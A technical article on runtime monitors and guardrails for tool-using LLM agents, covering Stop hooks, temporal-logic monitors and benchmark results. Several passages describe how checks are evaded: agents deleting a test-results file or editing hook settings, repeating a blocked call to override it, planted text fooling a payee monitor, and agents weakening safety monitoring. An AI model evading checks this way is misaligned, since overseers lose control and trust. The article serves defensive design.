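When a check in OpenAI's output guardrail fails, the SDK throws an error and halts the run. The application has to catch that error, add a message about the missing call and start the agent again. An output guardrail also runs only for the agent that produces the final output. If a refund agent issues the refund and then hands the conversation to a delivery agent, a guardrail attached only to the refund agent would never run. The retailer would have to attach the check to every agent that can answer the customer,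 or put it in the application around them all. OpenAI recommends placing validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

Claude Code's Stop hook has a built-in retry. The hook is usually a script, which can block by exiting with code 2 and writing its reason to the error output, or by exiting with code 0 and printing a JSON object containing `"decision": "block"` and a reason. Claude Code then keeps the turn open and passes the reason to Claude. Since June 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026), a Stop hook can also return feedback that continues the turn without Claude Code treating it as a hook error.

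The Stop hook controls whether the turn can end, but it doesn't hold back text. Claude Code streams each message as Claude writes it, and the hook runs after Claude has finished responding. A user may therefore read "All done, tests pass" before the hook blocks. A programmer watching the work can usually tolerate this, but a retailer using the same setup would send customers unchecked replies.

### Loop guards

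A hook that always blocks can trap an agent in a loop. For example, if the tests need a database that is offline, Claude can't make them pass by continuing to work. Claude Code therefore gives each Stop hook a value called `stop_hook_active`, which is true when a Stop hook has already made Claude continue.

Many scripts use this value simply to let the second attempt through. The script in codingwithroby's *The Stop Hook That Won’t Let Claude Lie to You* exits without blocking if `stop_hook_active` is true. Otherwise, it runs the project's tests and blocks if they fail. The demonstration script in *Stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, a code change that added similar hooks to OpenAI's Codex, also lets the second attempt through.

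This guard prevents an endless loop, but it also means the hook lets Claude stop on its second attempt even if the tests are still failing. For the retailer, that would mean stopping at 80 missing records instead of 8, and nobody would be told about the 80. A better guard counts the retries for each open entry, keeps blocking until the count reaches the limit, and then alerts a person.

Claude Code also has its own limit, which Matins (2026), a briefing on software changes, reported in mid-May. After Stop hooks have made Claude continue eight times in a row, a ninth block has no effect, and the turn ends with a warning to the user. The count resets whenever Claude calls a tool, which is reasonable if each call represents progress. An agent that looked up the same order between attempts might never reach the limit, though, so the hook still needs to keep its own total.

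For conditions that need judgement, Claude Code can use a model as the Stop hook. That model can return a reason to continue, or mark the condition as impossible to satisfy, which ends the turn. This is a sensible way to handle the offline-database problem, but if the second model is wrong, the agent can stop without meeting a requirement it could have met.

### Failing open or closed

The checker itself can crash or time out. A check that fails open then lets the response through, and one that fails closed withholds it.

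Claude Code's Stop hooks fail open. If the script is missing, crashes or times out, the turn ends normally. A script that runs can also fail to block by accident, because exit code 1, the conventional signal for an error, doesn't block unless the script also prints a valid block decision. For many other hooks, a developer can set `onFailure` to `"block"` so that a broken hook stops the action, but this setting has no effect on Stop hooks. Anthropic explains that blocking there sends Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. That is a good reason not to retry, but an operator who builds a separate harness could still hold the response for a person to review.

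OpenAI's documentation contains both policies. By default, the company's Guardrails library continues if a check can't run, for example because the model name is invalid. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, which may mislead readers who expect "safe" to mean closed. A strict setting raises an error instead. But for agents doing authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

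If the retailer's checker is down for an hour, the outage affects about 55 refunds. At a 2% skip rate, failing open would leave about one of them without a record, while failing closed would leave all 55 customers without an answer. Failing open is clearly better for an audit record that staff can add the next day, provided that the harness reports the outage and the nightly comparison still runs.

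A bank would probably decide differently for an agent that must freeze a card after a customer reports it stolen. One missed tool call in 50 could leave a thief with a working card, and a reply that says "your card is now frozen" would stop the customer from trying again. Failing closed would prevent the false reassurance but wouldn't freeze the card, so the bank would also need to send the case to a person immediately.

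### The ignored Stop hook

On April 24, 2026, a user of the technology forum Hacker News reported that Claude 4.7 was ignoring Stop hooks (*Tell HN*, 2026). The user's hook was meant to block Claude from stopping if it had changed source files without then running the tests. The user wrote that it had "worked perfectly until 4.7", but that Claude now "routinely" ignored it. The hook's script printed a block decision with a reason that began "MANDATORY TESTING REQUIREMENT VIOLATED" and listed the steps to take.

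This description could match two different failures. The enforcement code in Claude Code might have failed to apply the block, so the turn ended when it should have continued. Or Claude Code might have applied the block and given Claude the reason, as Anthropic documents, but Claude disregarded the message and wrote another response without running any tests.

The second explanation is more likely. The user blamed a change of model, and a hook script runs the same way with any model, but Claude's response to an instruction can easily change from one model to the next. The three product faults described in Anthropic's quality update are an unlikely cause, because the company had fixed them by April 20, four days before the report.

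The timing doesn't settle the matter, since Claude Code also changes often. Another possible explanation is that the script's output was invalid JSON. In the post, the quoted reason runs over several lines, and JSON doesn't allow a raw line break inside quotation marks. Under Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code would treat such output as an error and let the turn end. But the same hook had apparently worked before, and people often add line breaks to make code readable in a post, so this is a weaker explanation than a disregarded message. A transcript could show which explanation is right. If the hook's reason appeared and Claude then wrote another message, the block had worked.

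If Claude disregarded the message, that also doesn't explain how the turn ended. Claude Code didn't yet have its limit of eight, so a hook that kept blocking would have kept Claude going indefinitely. If Claude did finish without running the tests, something else must have allowed the turn to end, such as a guard that let the second attempt through or a user who interrupted the run.

*`subagentStart` Hook Deny Is Not Enforced*, a user report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a failure of the first kind. The user had written a hook to stop the agent from starting helper agents on unapproved models. The hook was set to fail closed, but the user reported that Cursor didn't enforce its denial. Rewording the message couldn't fix that, because the denial was supposed to take effect in code.

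A simple fix for the Hacker News user's problem is to have the hook run the tests itself, as the scripts by codingwithroby and nader do. Claude might still fail to fix a broken test, but it can't skip the test run. A Stop hook can require another pass through the loop, but it doesn't determine what Claude does in that pass. Any rule that has to hold every time therefore needs a last step that doesn't depend on the model reading a message, such as having code make the tool call or sending the case to a person.

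### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the check, and it could do so without bad intent. If a hook keeps returning an error while the agent is trying to finish a task, the agent might treat the hook as a fault to fix. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

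The hooks in nader's demonstration stop the agent from editing several protected locations, but the folder with the test results isn't among them. If the results file doesn't exist, the Stop hook lets the turn end, so an agent could escape the check by deleting that file with an ordinary command. This matters little in a teaching example, but a production system should protect the results file and rerun the tests if it is missing.

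The hook's configuration needs the same protection. Claude Code normally picks up changes to its settings files while running, so an agent with permission to edit a project's settings could remove a hook partway through a task. Companies can instead put hooks in managed settings, which administrators control. User and project settings can't disable those hooks, and an administrator can block all hooks from other sources. The files a managed hook reads also have to be outside the agent's control, or the agent could leave the hook in place and change the evidence.

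A separate service is safer still, because it can receive refund results directly from the payment system and audit results from the audit service, and run under an account the agent has no credentials for. The agent can then check whether an entry is open, but only a response from the audit service can close it. The shop's support agent needs less protection than a coding agent, because none of its three tools can edit a file or run a command.

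## Formal rules for order and for unfinished duties

The ledger in the end-of-turn check covers one kind of rule, and a programmer must write its logic by hand. A company manual may contain dozens of rules about order, and some of them interact. Several research groups therefore write such rules in a formal language and use a general-purpose program, called a monitor, to apply them to the trace. They can then add a rule by adding a formula, and anyone who can read the formula can tell exactly which traces it allows.

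### From a sentence to a formula

Most of these languages build on linear temporal logic (LTL), which gives exact definitions to words such as "always" and "eventually". An LTL formula is true or false at a particular event in a trace. Three operators are enough for the refund agent:

- G φ ("always") is true if φ holds at this event and at every later one.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ holds at this event or at some later one.
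- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true if φ holds at every event before the first one where ψ holds. If ψ never holds, φ has to hold to the end.

Logicians developed LTL for systems that run indefinitely, where there is always more time for a condition to come true. An agent's run ends, so monitors for agents use a finite-trace version, in which F φ ("eventually φ") is false if the trace ends before φ has held.

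The shop's audit rule becomes:

```
G( refund(x) → F audit(x) )
```

The arrow means "implies". The term `refund(x)` is true at an event where the payment system confirms a refund for order x, and `audit(x)` is true where the audit service confirms a record for it. The identity check is a prerequisite, so it uses "weak until", with ¬ for "not":

```
¬attempt(x) W verified(x)
```

Here `attempt(x)` is true as soon as the model proposes a refund, because a gate has to act before the money moves. The audit rule can be applied only once the result is known, since a failed refund needs no record. Anand and colleagues' MENTOR system makes the same distinction in its rule language, where some terms depend only on a proposed call and the history, while others also depend on the call's outcome.

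The formula `F refund(x) → F audit(x)` looks like the audit rule, but it accepts a run in which the agent writes the record first and pays the refund afterwards. `F audit(x)` alone requires a record even when nobody has asked for a refund. The audit rule itself has the same problem as the ledger when one order has two refunds. Unless x is the refund number, a single later record satisfies the rule for both.

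Plain LTL has no variables, so a monitor needs a separate copy of the rule for each value of x. In AgentLTL, the system from Elkoussy and Perez, a function extracts a list of values from the trace, and the checker tests the rule on each one. MENTOR also tracks each case separately. In its travel example, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

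### What is still owed after each event

A monitor doesn't have to reread the whole trace every time something happens. It can split each formula into a part about the current event and a part about the rest of the run:

```
G φ    =  φ now, and G φ from the next event on
F φ    =  φ now, or F φ from the next event on
φ W ψ  =  ψ now, or (φ now, and φ W ψ from the next event on)
```

After each event, the monitor updates the rule with what just happened and keeps only the part that still has to be satisfied. The table applies this to a five-event run in which the first attempt to write the audit record fails.

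| Event | Identity rule still requires | Audit rule still requires | May the run end here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order lookup for 7731 | No refund attempt before verification | A record after any later refund | Yes |
| 2. Identity check succeeds | Nothing | A record after any later refund | Yes |
| 3. Refund succeeds | Nothing | `F audit(7731)`, and a record after any later refund | No |
| 4. Audit call returns an error | Nothing | `F audit(7731)`, and a record after any later refund | No |
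| 5. Audit call succeeds | Nothing | A record after any later refund | Yes |

The last column follows from how the operators are evaluated at the end of a trace. A leftover F is false because the event it requires never occurred, while a leftover G or W is true because no events remain that could violate it.

If the agent had skipped the identity check, the refund attempt at event 3 would have made the identity formula permanently false. The ledger in the previous section stores the leftover `F audit(7731)` as an open entry.

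### What stopping a run can enforce

The identity rule is a safety property, which means that any trace that breaks it has a finite prefix that no continuation can make compliant. The audit rule is a liveness property, so any finite trace can still be extended into one that complies. However many refunds the agent has left unrecorded, it could in principle record them all next.

Security researchers studied the difference long before LLM agents existed. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. It modelled them as security automata, which have a set of states and a table of the steps allowed in each state. If the program's next step has no entry for the current state, the monitor terminates the program. The identity rule needs only two states. The automaton starts in "unverified",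 where the table has no entry for a refund attempt, and a successful identity check moves it to "verified", where the table has one.

Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In one of his examples, which is close to the refund case, an automaton can stop a seller who has been paid for a service from doing anything except providing it, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor could block every call except `record_refund_audit` after a refund, but the agent could still stop making calls. Terminating the run wouldn't help, because the rule forbids a run that ends with an unrecorded refund.

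A deadline turns an "eventually" requirement into a safety property, because a violation then happens at a definite moment. Schneider concluded that these monitors can enforce a limit counted in steps but not one counted in seconds, because a monitor can halt a program before its next step but can't stop time from passing. They therefore can't enforce the compliance officer's rule about logging access within 60 seconds. A step limit is also less useful than it sounds, because the monitor enforces it by halting the run, which leaves the record missing.

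An end-of-turn check avoids the problem by treating the reply as an event:

```
G( refund(x) → (¬reply W audit(x)) )
```

This is a safety property, so blocking is enough to enforce it. It is also weaker than the audit rule, because a run that crashes after the refund but before any reply satisfies this formula and leaves no record.

Schneider also considered monitors that notify the program of a violation instead of terminating it, so that it can try a different step. Such notices don't enlarge the set of rules a monitor can guarantee, because the program may ignore them. The same limit applies to the retry messages of an end-of-turn check.

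### Monitors that can add or hold back actions

Five years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a more powerful monitor can enforce more policies. They compared a truncation automaton, which can only accept the next action or halt the program, with their edit automaton, which can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it never attempted.

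They set two conditions for enforcement. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it does not change the meaning of a run that already complies. Without the transparency condition, a monitor could enforce most rules by blocking everything.

For the refund agent, an edit automaton could wait until the model tries to reply and then insert any missing audit call before the reply. A compliant run passes unchanged, so the monitor is transparent. If the monitor instead inserted the call immediately after the refund and the model still had the audit tool, the model might write a second record, so the monitor would also have to suppress the model's call. Having code make the audit call and removing the tool from the model's list, as in the earlier version of the shop's harness, has the same effect.

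A monitor can enforce some duties by suppressing actions, without inserting any. It holds back the triggering action until the program has also proposed the required one, then releases both. The in-car assistant from Bouchekir and colleagues did roughly this with its air conditioning and windows. The method does not work for the shop's refunds, because the shop has to send a refund before the agent can record it.

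Ligatti and colleagues also proved that, for programs that never stop, edit automata can enforce any reasonable "infinite renewal" property. An endless trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. This class contains every safety property and some liveness properties. A rule that every refund must be recorded would fit if an always-on refund agent kept returning to a point where no refund was unrecorded. The rule would fall outside the class if a new refund always arrived before the agent had recorded the last one, because the agent would never be fully up to date, even though every refund might eventually be recorded.

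The theory assumes that the monitor can perform the inserted action. In agents it often can't, because code can't supply the arguments of a call such as `book_collection`. For such calls, the monitor can only withhold the reply and prompt the model to make the call.

### The refund rule in four systems

Four recent systems apply monitors to LLM agents, and they differ most in how they treat obligations.

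Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language whose rules have a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. The trigger can be a proposed tool call, a change in the environment or the agent's attempt to finish. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, run a chosen action or tell the model about the violation so that it can plan a correction. One of their examples asks the user for confirmation if a bank transfer would go to someone outside the family. In the same language, the shop's audit rule might look like this:

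```
rule @record_refunds
trigger agent_finish
check has_unrecorded_refund
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

AgentSpec has no operator for "eventually", so the shop's programmer has to write `has_unrecorded_refund` as a Python function that searches the trace. This puts the logic of the obligation in ordinary code, much like the ledger. The rule's strength depends on the enforcement chosen. With `stop`, the monitor is a truncation automaton and can't make the agent record the refund. With `invoke_action`, it can insert the audit call itself, if code can supply the order number and amount.

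Agent-C, the system from Kamath and colleagues, has temporal operators called Before, After and Seq. They define each one in first-order logic, and a solver checks the formulas against the trace. The nearest version of the audit rule is:

```
After( issue_refund(order_id=a), True,
       record_refund_audit(order_id=b), a == b )
```

`After` can compare the arguments of the two calls but can't refer to their results. Under this formula, a refund that the payment system rejected would still require a record, and an audit call that returned an error would count as that record. `Before` can use the results of earlier calls and can also query the tools' own data through read-only functions. For example, one of the paper's rules allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. The monitor looks up the original method in the order database because it may not appear in the trace.

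AgentLTL and MENTOR both have "always", "eventually" and "weak until", and both can refer to results, so the shop could write the audit rule in either one almost exactly as above. MENTOR requires exceptions to be written into the formula. If a manager may waive the record, for example, the duty becomes `F (audit(x) ∨ waived(x))`, where ∨ means "or". Without that exception, the duty stays open after the waiver.

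### Checks during the run

All four systems can block a refund that comes before the identity check, but they don't all make the block final. AgentLTL assigns each rule a severity level. At the "block and warn" level, the checker rejects the call and sends the model a warning. If the model's next call uses the same tool and the same arguments, the checker treats it as a deliberate override and lets it run. An agent could therefore refund an unverified customer by making the same call twice in a row. At the "soft block" level, repeating the call doesn't override the block, and the run ends after a set number of blocked attempts.

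AgentLTL checks a rule at runtime only if the rule has a "bad prefix", meaning a partial trace that violates the rule however the run continues. Pure "eventually" rules, which only require something to happen at some point, have no bad prefix, so AgentLTL leaves them to be scored after the run.

A limit in steps does have a bad prefix, and AgentLTL includes a `WithinSteps` operator for such limits. The shop could require the audit call within two calls of a refund, but this wouldn't catch the usual failure, in which the agent skips the audit record and replies. The checker runs only when the model proposes a tool call, and a reply isn't a tool call. `WithinSteps` is also defined to measure only from the first refund in the run.

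The systems also differ in how they handle calls that break no rule themselves but make a duty impossible to fulfil. Suppose the shop forbids new records on an order once the agent has closed it with `close_order`. If the agent closes order 7731 while its refund is unrecorded, it breaks neither this rule nor the audit rule at that moment, but it can no longer comply with both.

Agent-C would reject the closure. Before each call, its solver adds the call to the trace and checks whether any continuation satisfies all the rules together, and here none does. MENTOR would reject it too, because it computes in advance which calls make a later violation unavoidable. AgentLTL's published algorithm tests each rule separately, so it would allow the closure and then block the audit call. The broken obligation would show up only in the score. AgentSpec would stop the closure only if someone had foreseen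 the problem and written a rule for it.

MENTOR finds these dead ends by turning its formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a tool call at each of its positions, and the environment then chooses the result. Each position records what the rules still require, as the middle columns of the table above do. A call that breaks a rule leads to a losing position. The call `done`, which ends the run, leads to the winning position only if no duty is open.

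A program analyses this game once per manual and labels the calls available at each position. Unsafe calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. Progressing calls bring an open duty closer to completion. All other calls are allowed but don't advance a duty. After a refund, `record_refund_audit` would be progressing, `done` would be unsafe, and another order lookup would be neither. The agent can therefore choose when to write the record, as long as it does so before finishing.

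### When the agent tries to finish

The greatest difference appears when the agent has refunded the customer and wants to end the run without a record.

| System | What happens | Who makes the missing call |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The operator's hand-written check fires, if there is one | Code or the model, depending on the rule |
| Agent-C | The run ends with an error, and the harness withholds the text | Nobody |
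| AgentLTL | The run ends, and its compliance score drops | Nobody |
| MENTOR | The monitor refuses `done` and suggests the audit call | The model |

Agent-C detects the open duty by adding an "end" event to the trace. Its formulas specify that no tool call can follow this event, so the solver can't satisfy the audit rule with a future call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with its formal rules, but they don't prove that a run will end normally. If an agent refunds a customer without recording it, the run ends with an error instead of giving the agent another chance to record the refund, which stays unrecorded until someone acts on the error.

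MENTOR gives the agent more chances to make a required call, but it doesn't guarantee the call either. In one set of Anand and colleagues' experiments, an agent could make up to 40 calls, and the monitor stopped rejecting `done` after 25, even if a duty was still open. An operator would still have to add an escalation step at that point.

MENTOR also acts only on tool calls, and Anand and colleagues state that it isn't suitable for settings where the agent has to talk to people. The shop's agent talks to customers all day. To use MENTOR, the shop would at least have to make the agent send its replies through a tool call that the monitor can refuse, and the monitor still couldn't check the wording.

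### Guiding the model to the missing call

When a call is simply blocked, the model gets no guidance on what to do instead and may repeat the call until it runs out of attempts. MENTOR can provide that guidance in two ways.

The prompt version adds text to tool results. When it blocks a call, it gives the model the sentence of the manual that the call would violate and a specific call to make first. If the arguments are at fault, a solver works out permitted values. For example, if an agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, the prompt version suggests the same flight in economy. When a call is allowed but a duty is still open, the result includes a list of open duties and a call that would advance one of them. After a refund, this list would appear in the refund result, much like the `reminder` field in the shop's hand-written version, but MENTOR generates it from the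 formula, for every rule in the manual.

The token version changes the probabilities from which the software draws the model's next token. It sets the probability of tokens that can lead only to unsafe calls to zero, and adds a bonus to tokens that continue a progressing call:

new score = p(token) + η × b

Here p is the original probability, η is a fixed strength that Anand and colleagues set to 0.5, and b is a counter that starts at 1 and goes up each time the agent passes over the progressing call. The software then rescales the scores to add up to 1.

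Suppose that after a refund, the model is choosing a tool name and gives `done` a probability of 0.4, an order lookup 0.5 and the audit call 0.1. The monitor removes `done` and adds a bonus of 0.5 to the audit call, raising it to 0.6. After rescaling, the audit call has a probability of 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%. If the agent looks up the order anyway and the original probabilities stay the same, the next bonus is 1.0, and the probability of the audit call rises to 1.1 / 1.6, or about 69%. The model can still look something up before it writes the audit record.

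The token version of the monitor removes a token only if every tool name it could lead to is unsafe, because names such as `book_flight` and `book_train` may share their first token. It also constrains each argument separately, so it could allow two values that are acceptable alone but forbidden together. The complete call therefore goes through the ordinary check as well. Because the monitor leaves tokens outside tool calls unchanged, it can't make a model start a call.

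Agent-C also intervenes during generation, but it discards bad calls instead of promoting useful ones. With an open model, it can delete an argument of the wrong type and regenerate only that argument. The solver then checks the completed call against the rules, and if the check fails, Agent-C backtracks to the tool name. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C checks each finished call and, if it fails, resends the whole input, which adds to the cost with every attempt. MENTOR's token version also needs these probabilities, and a developer has to rebuild it for each model's tool-call format. With a commercial model, an operator can use only MENTOR's prompt version, which depends on the model following the advice.

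### Who writes the formulas

A monitor enforces the formula, which may differ from what the manual's author meant. Schneider pointed out that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the term "send" covers every way the program can send one, including obscure ones. Similarly, if the shop's agent can also issue store credit through another tool, `refund(x)` has to cover that tool, or the monitor won't require a record of those payments.

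AgentLTL relies on domain experts to write the rules for real deployments. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they didn't study how people make mistakes in these rules or how those mistakes would affect the scores. LTL is also easy to misread, and Anand and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that even experts struggle to turn requirements into formulas.

Alternatively, a model can translate the manual. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write AgentSpec rules and the code for their conditions, given a description of the agent, its tools and a few sample rules. For self-driving cars, human-written rules prevented traffic violations in all eight test scenarios, while o1's rules prevented them in five. Current models are much stronger, so the gap may now be smaller.

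MENTOR checks its translation of the manual for consistency. One model, the translator, turns the manual into formulas. Another, the evaluator, reads the same manual and writes test traces, labelling each as compliant or not. Ordinary code then runs the formulas on the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels. The translator can correct a formula or contest a label by citing the manual, and a third model settles any remaining disputes. This process repeats until the formulas and labels agree, or for a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this work and found that weaker models produced worse rules.

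The non-compliant test traces are essential. If the translator misspells a tool name so that the audit rule's trigger never occurs, the formula is true of every trace, and compliant examples can't reveal the mistake. A trace with a refund and no record would reveal it, because the evaluator would label the trace non-compliant but the formula would be true of it.

Anand and colleagues make clear that agreement doesn't prove that the formulas capture the manual. The tests cover only situations that the evaluator came up with, and both models can misread a sentence in the same way. If both leave out partial refunds, the formulas and the labels will agree perfectly while partial refunds go unrecorded. MENTOR keeps the source sentence with each formula, so a person who knows the shop's procedures could compare them and look for sentences in the manual that have no formula.

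A formula can only be checked against events that a program can recognise. When a customer's request or a tool's result is free text, MENTOR uses another model to convert it into a fixed set of labels, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision even if the formula is correct.

### What a single call can show

Formal rules are worth the effort only if the trace contains the history they refer to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They ran the MonPoly monitor over recorded traces from existing security benchmarks, without running any agents, and wrote their formulas in an extension of LTL with variables and time limits.

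Their basic rules required approval before five kinds of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. They call these rules obligations, but each is a prerequisite in the sense used here. The rules were tested on GPT-4o's runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether planted text can hijack an agent. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs.

The formal logic contributed nothing to those figures. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, so the rules flagged every risky action, and a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes. Approvals do appear in traces from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark described above. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent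 made a change.

History did help with another rule. In two banking runs, an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. One payment goes to a supplier that appears in the transaction history, and the other goes to an account number an attacker planted in an email. A check on the last call alone can't tell them apart unless it knows the account's usual payees. When Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule to flag only payees with no earlier record in the account data, false alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, and detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The harmless group had only 25 runs, but the result also held in a larger comparison across models.

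An attacker may also be able to write part of the history. One planted line that looked like an account entry made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The researchers fixed this by trusting a payee only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. After that, the attack never succeeded, and the detection and false-alarm rates didn't change. For the refund agent, `audit(x)` should likewise come only from the audit service's response to a recorded call, not from text that resembles such a response.

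Checking a time limit also requires a record of earlier events. Under a rule that consent to export data lasts 24 hours, the monitor accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. Kekatos and colleagues had to write these example logs themselves because none of the three security benchmarks recorded timestamps.

The study proposes that every logged event have 12 fields, including the time, the object of the action, an approval number, the state before and after, and how far the source can be trusted. The harness has this information when it runs a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. The study's rules all check what happened before a risky action, so it didn't test duties that remain open after one. To check those duties, the log also needs an event marking the end of the turn or run, because that is when a missing record becomes a violation.

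## Whether enforcement improves compliance and task success

A monitor can guarantee that no refund goes out before an identity check, but not that the customer gets a refund. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often agents break a rule and how often they finish the job without breaking one. The case for runtime checks depends on a blocked agent correcting itself and carrying on. If it gives up instead, the check prevents the violation but the customer doesn't get help.

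### Tools that accept forbidden calls

Enforcement can help most where the tools don't check the rules themselves. In the airline part of τ²-bench, `cancel_reservation` confirms that a booking exists and then cancels it. The airline's policy also takes into account the fare, the timing, any insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, but the tool checks none of these. Such policy-permissive tools let 78% of the airline failures pass without an error. The equivalent retail tool enforces its own rules, so a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing.

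*Reason Less, Verify More* added four pre-execution gates to the airline tools. They reject cancellations that the fare rules forbid, incorrect baggage changes, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent hasn't looked up. The model receives the reason for each rejection.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
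|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

GPT-4o-mini's gain was replicated, so it probably wasn't due to a lucky set of runs. The replication used the same 50 tasks, however, so it doesn't show that the gates would help as much on new ones. The GPT-5.2 result hasn't been replicated, and its interval almost includes zero. Gates also made GPT-4o-mini more consistent, raising its pass^5 from 8% to 26%.

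Most of the improvement came from tasks where a gate rejected something. On the 26 such tasks for GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was small enough to be chance. Two-thirds of the runs with gates on those 26 tasks still failed, including all five runs of one task in which the agent kept running into the same rejection. Gates worked best on a task where the customer lies to obtain a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

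Gates added little where tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, largely because a bug made a gate reject corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a benchmark for function calling, a gate that checked calls against the tools' declared formats never fired in 200 cases. An operator who controls a permissive tool's code could therefore get much the same benefit by putting the rule there.

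### Gate precision

A gate's precision is the share of its rejections that are correct. The airline study counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution does not include the rejected change. It audited the four gates and a fifth candidate, then measured how success changed when it removed each one from the set of five.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections | Precision | Change in success without it (points) |
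|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Record read before change | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, so in production it would mostly have blocked legitimate requests. The study credits the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, but removing that gate lowered success by only two points, far less than the 12-point gain from the original four gates. Other gates may have stopped some of the same cancellations, or the difference may be noise. The passenger-count gate was never wrong, yet success was higher without it, possibly because a correct rejection can still leave an agent stuck.

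Only the gate that requires the agent to read a record before making a change enforces a mandatory call, and the 78% figure probably understates how well it did so. If an agent proposes the right change without the required lookup, the gate correctly applies the rule by blocking it. The audit counts that rejection as a mistake because the reference solution makes the same change.

Precision also depends on how often agents break the rule. Suppose a gate catches every violation and wrongly rejects 1% of permitted calls. If 10% of proposed calls are violations, its precision is 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.009), or about 92%. With a better model that breaks the rule in 0.5% of calls, precision falls to about 33%, although the gate hasn't changed. An operator who upgrades the model should therefore audit the gates again.

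### Compliance without completion

Kamath and colleagues evaluate Agent-C, their formal monitor, on two measures. Conformance is the share of runs that broke no rule. Utility is the share of runs that broke no rule and completed the customer's task. The table shows both measures with and without Agent-C on ordinary τ-bench requests.

| Model | Domain | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
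| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

Agent-C's design guarantees conformance to its formal rules, so the utility figures are more informative because they show how often preventing a violation led to a completed task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, Agent-C eliminated violations that had affected 30% of runs, but compliant completions rose by only 1.5 points. On net, nearly all of those runs went from breaking a rule to failing without breaking one. Qwen3-32B gained much more utility on the retail tasks, where conformance rose by 62 points and utility by 28.

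Sometimes the operator only wants the agent to stop. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail scenarios in which a customer seeks something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful actions in 29% of these runs without the Agent-C monitor and in none with it. The monitor also slowed the agent down on ordinary tasks, where Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with it and 333 without it.

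*PolicyGuide* separates tasks where the agent must refuse a change from tasks where it must complete one. It compares an unguarded GPT-5.4 agent with two methods that use a second model to supervise the agent. PolicyGuard checks each proposed change and explains what is missing. PolicyGuide tracks every open request through a workflow and tells the agent the next step before the agent replies. The figures are pass^4.

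| Supervision | Airline, must refuse | Airline, must complete | Telecom, must refuse | Telecom, must complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 19.2% | 44.2% | 4.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 19.2% | 48.8% | 2.8% |
| PolicyGuide | 91.7% | 34.6% | 72.1% | 54.9% |

Checking individual changes improved refusals but not completions. ToolGuard, which uses ordinary code for its checks, had the same result, raising airline refusals to 87.5% and leaving completions at 19.2%. Telecom illustrates why completions did not improve, since much of the work there is diagnosing a fault, giving the customer instructions and confirming the result, so a guard may have no change to inspect. PolicyGuide can intervene earlier but costs about $0.40 per conversation.

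Guidance didn't have an advantage in every case. In retail, PolicyGuide's overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the airline agent, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide both raised completions from 50.0% to 57.7%. A more capable agent may need only the reason for a rejection to work out what to do next.

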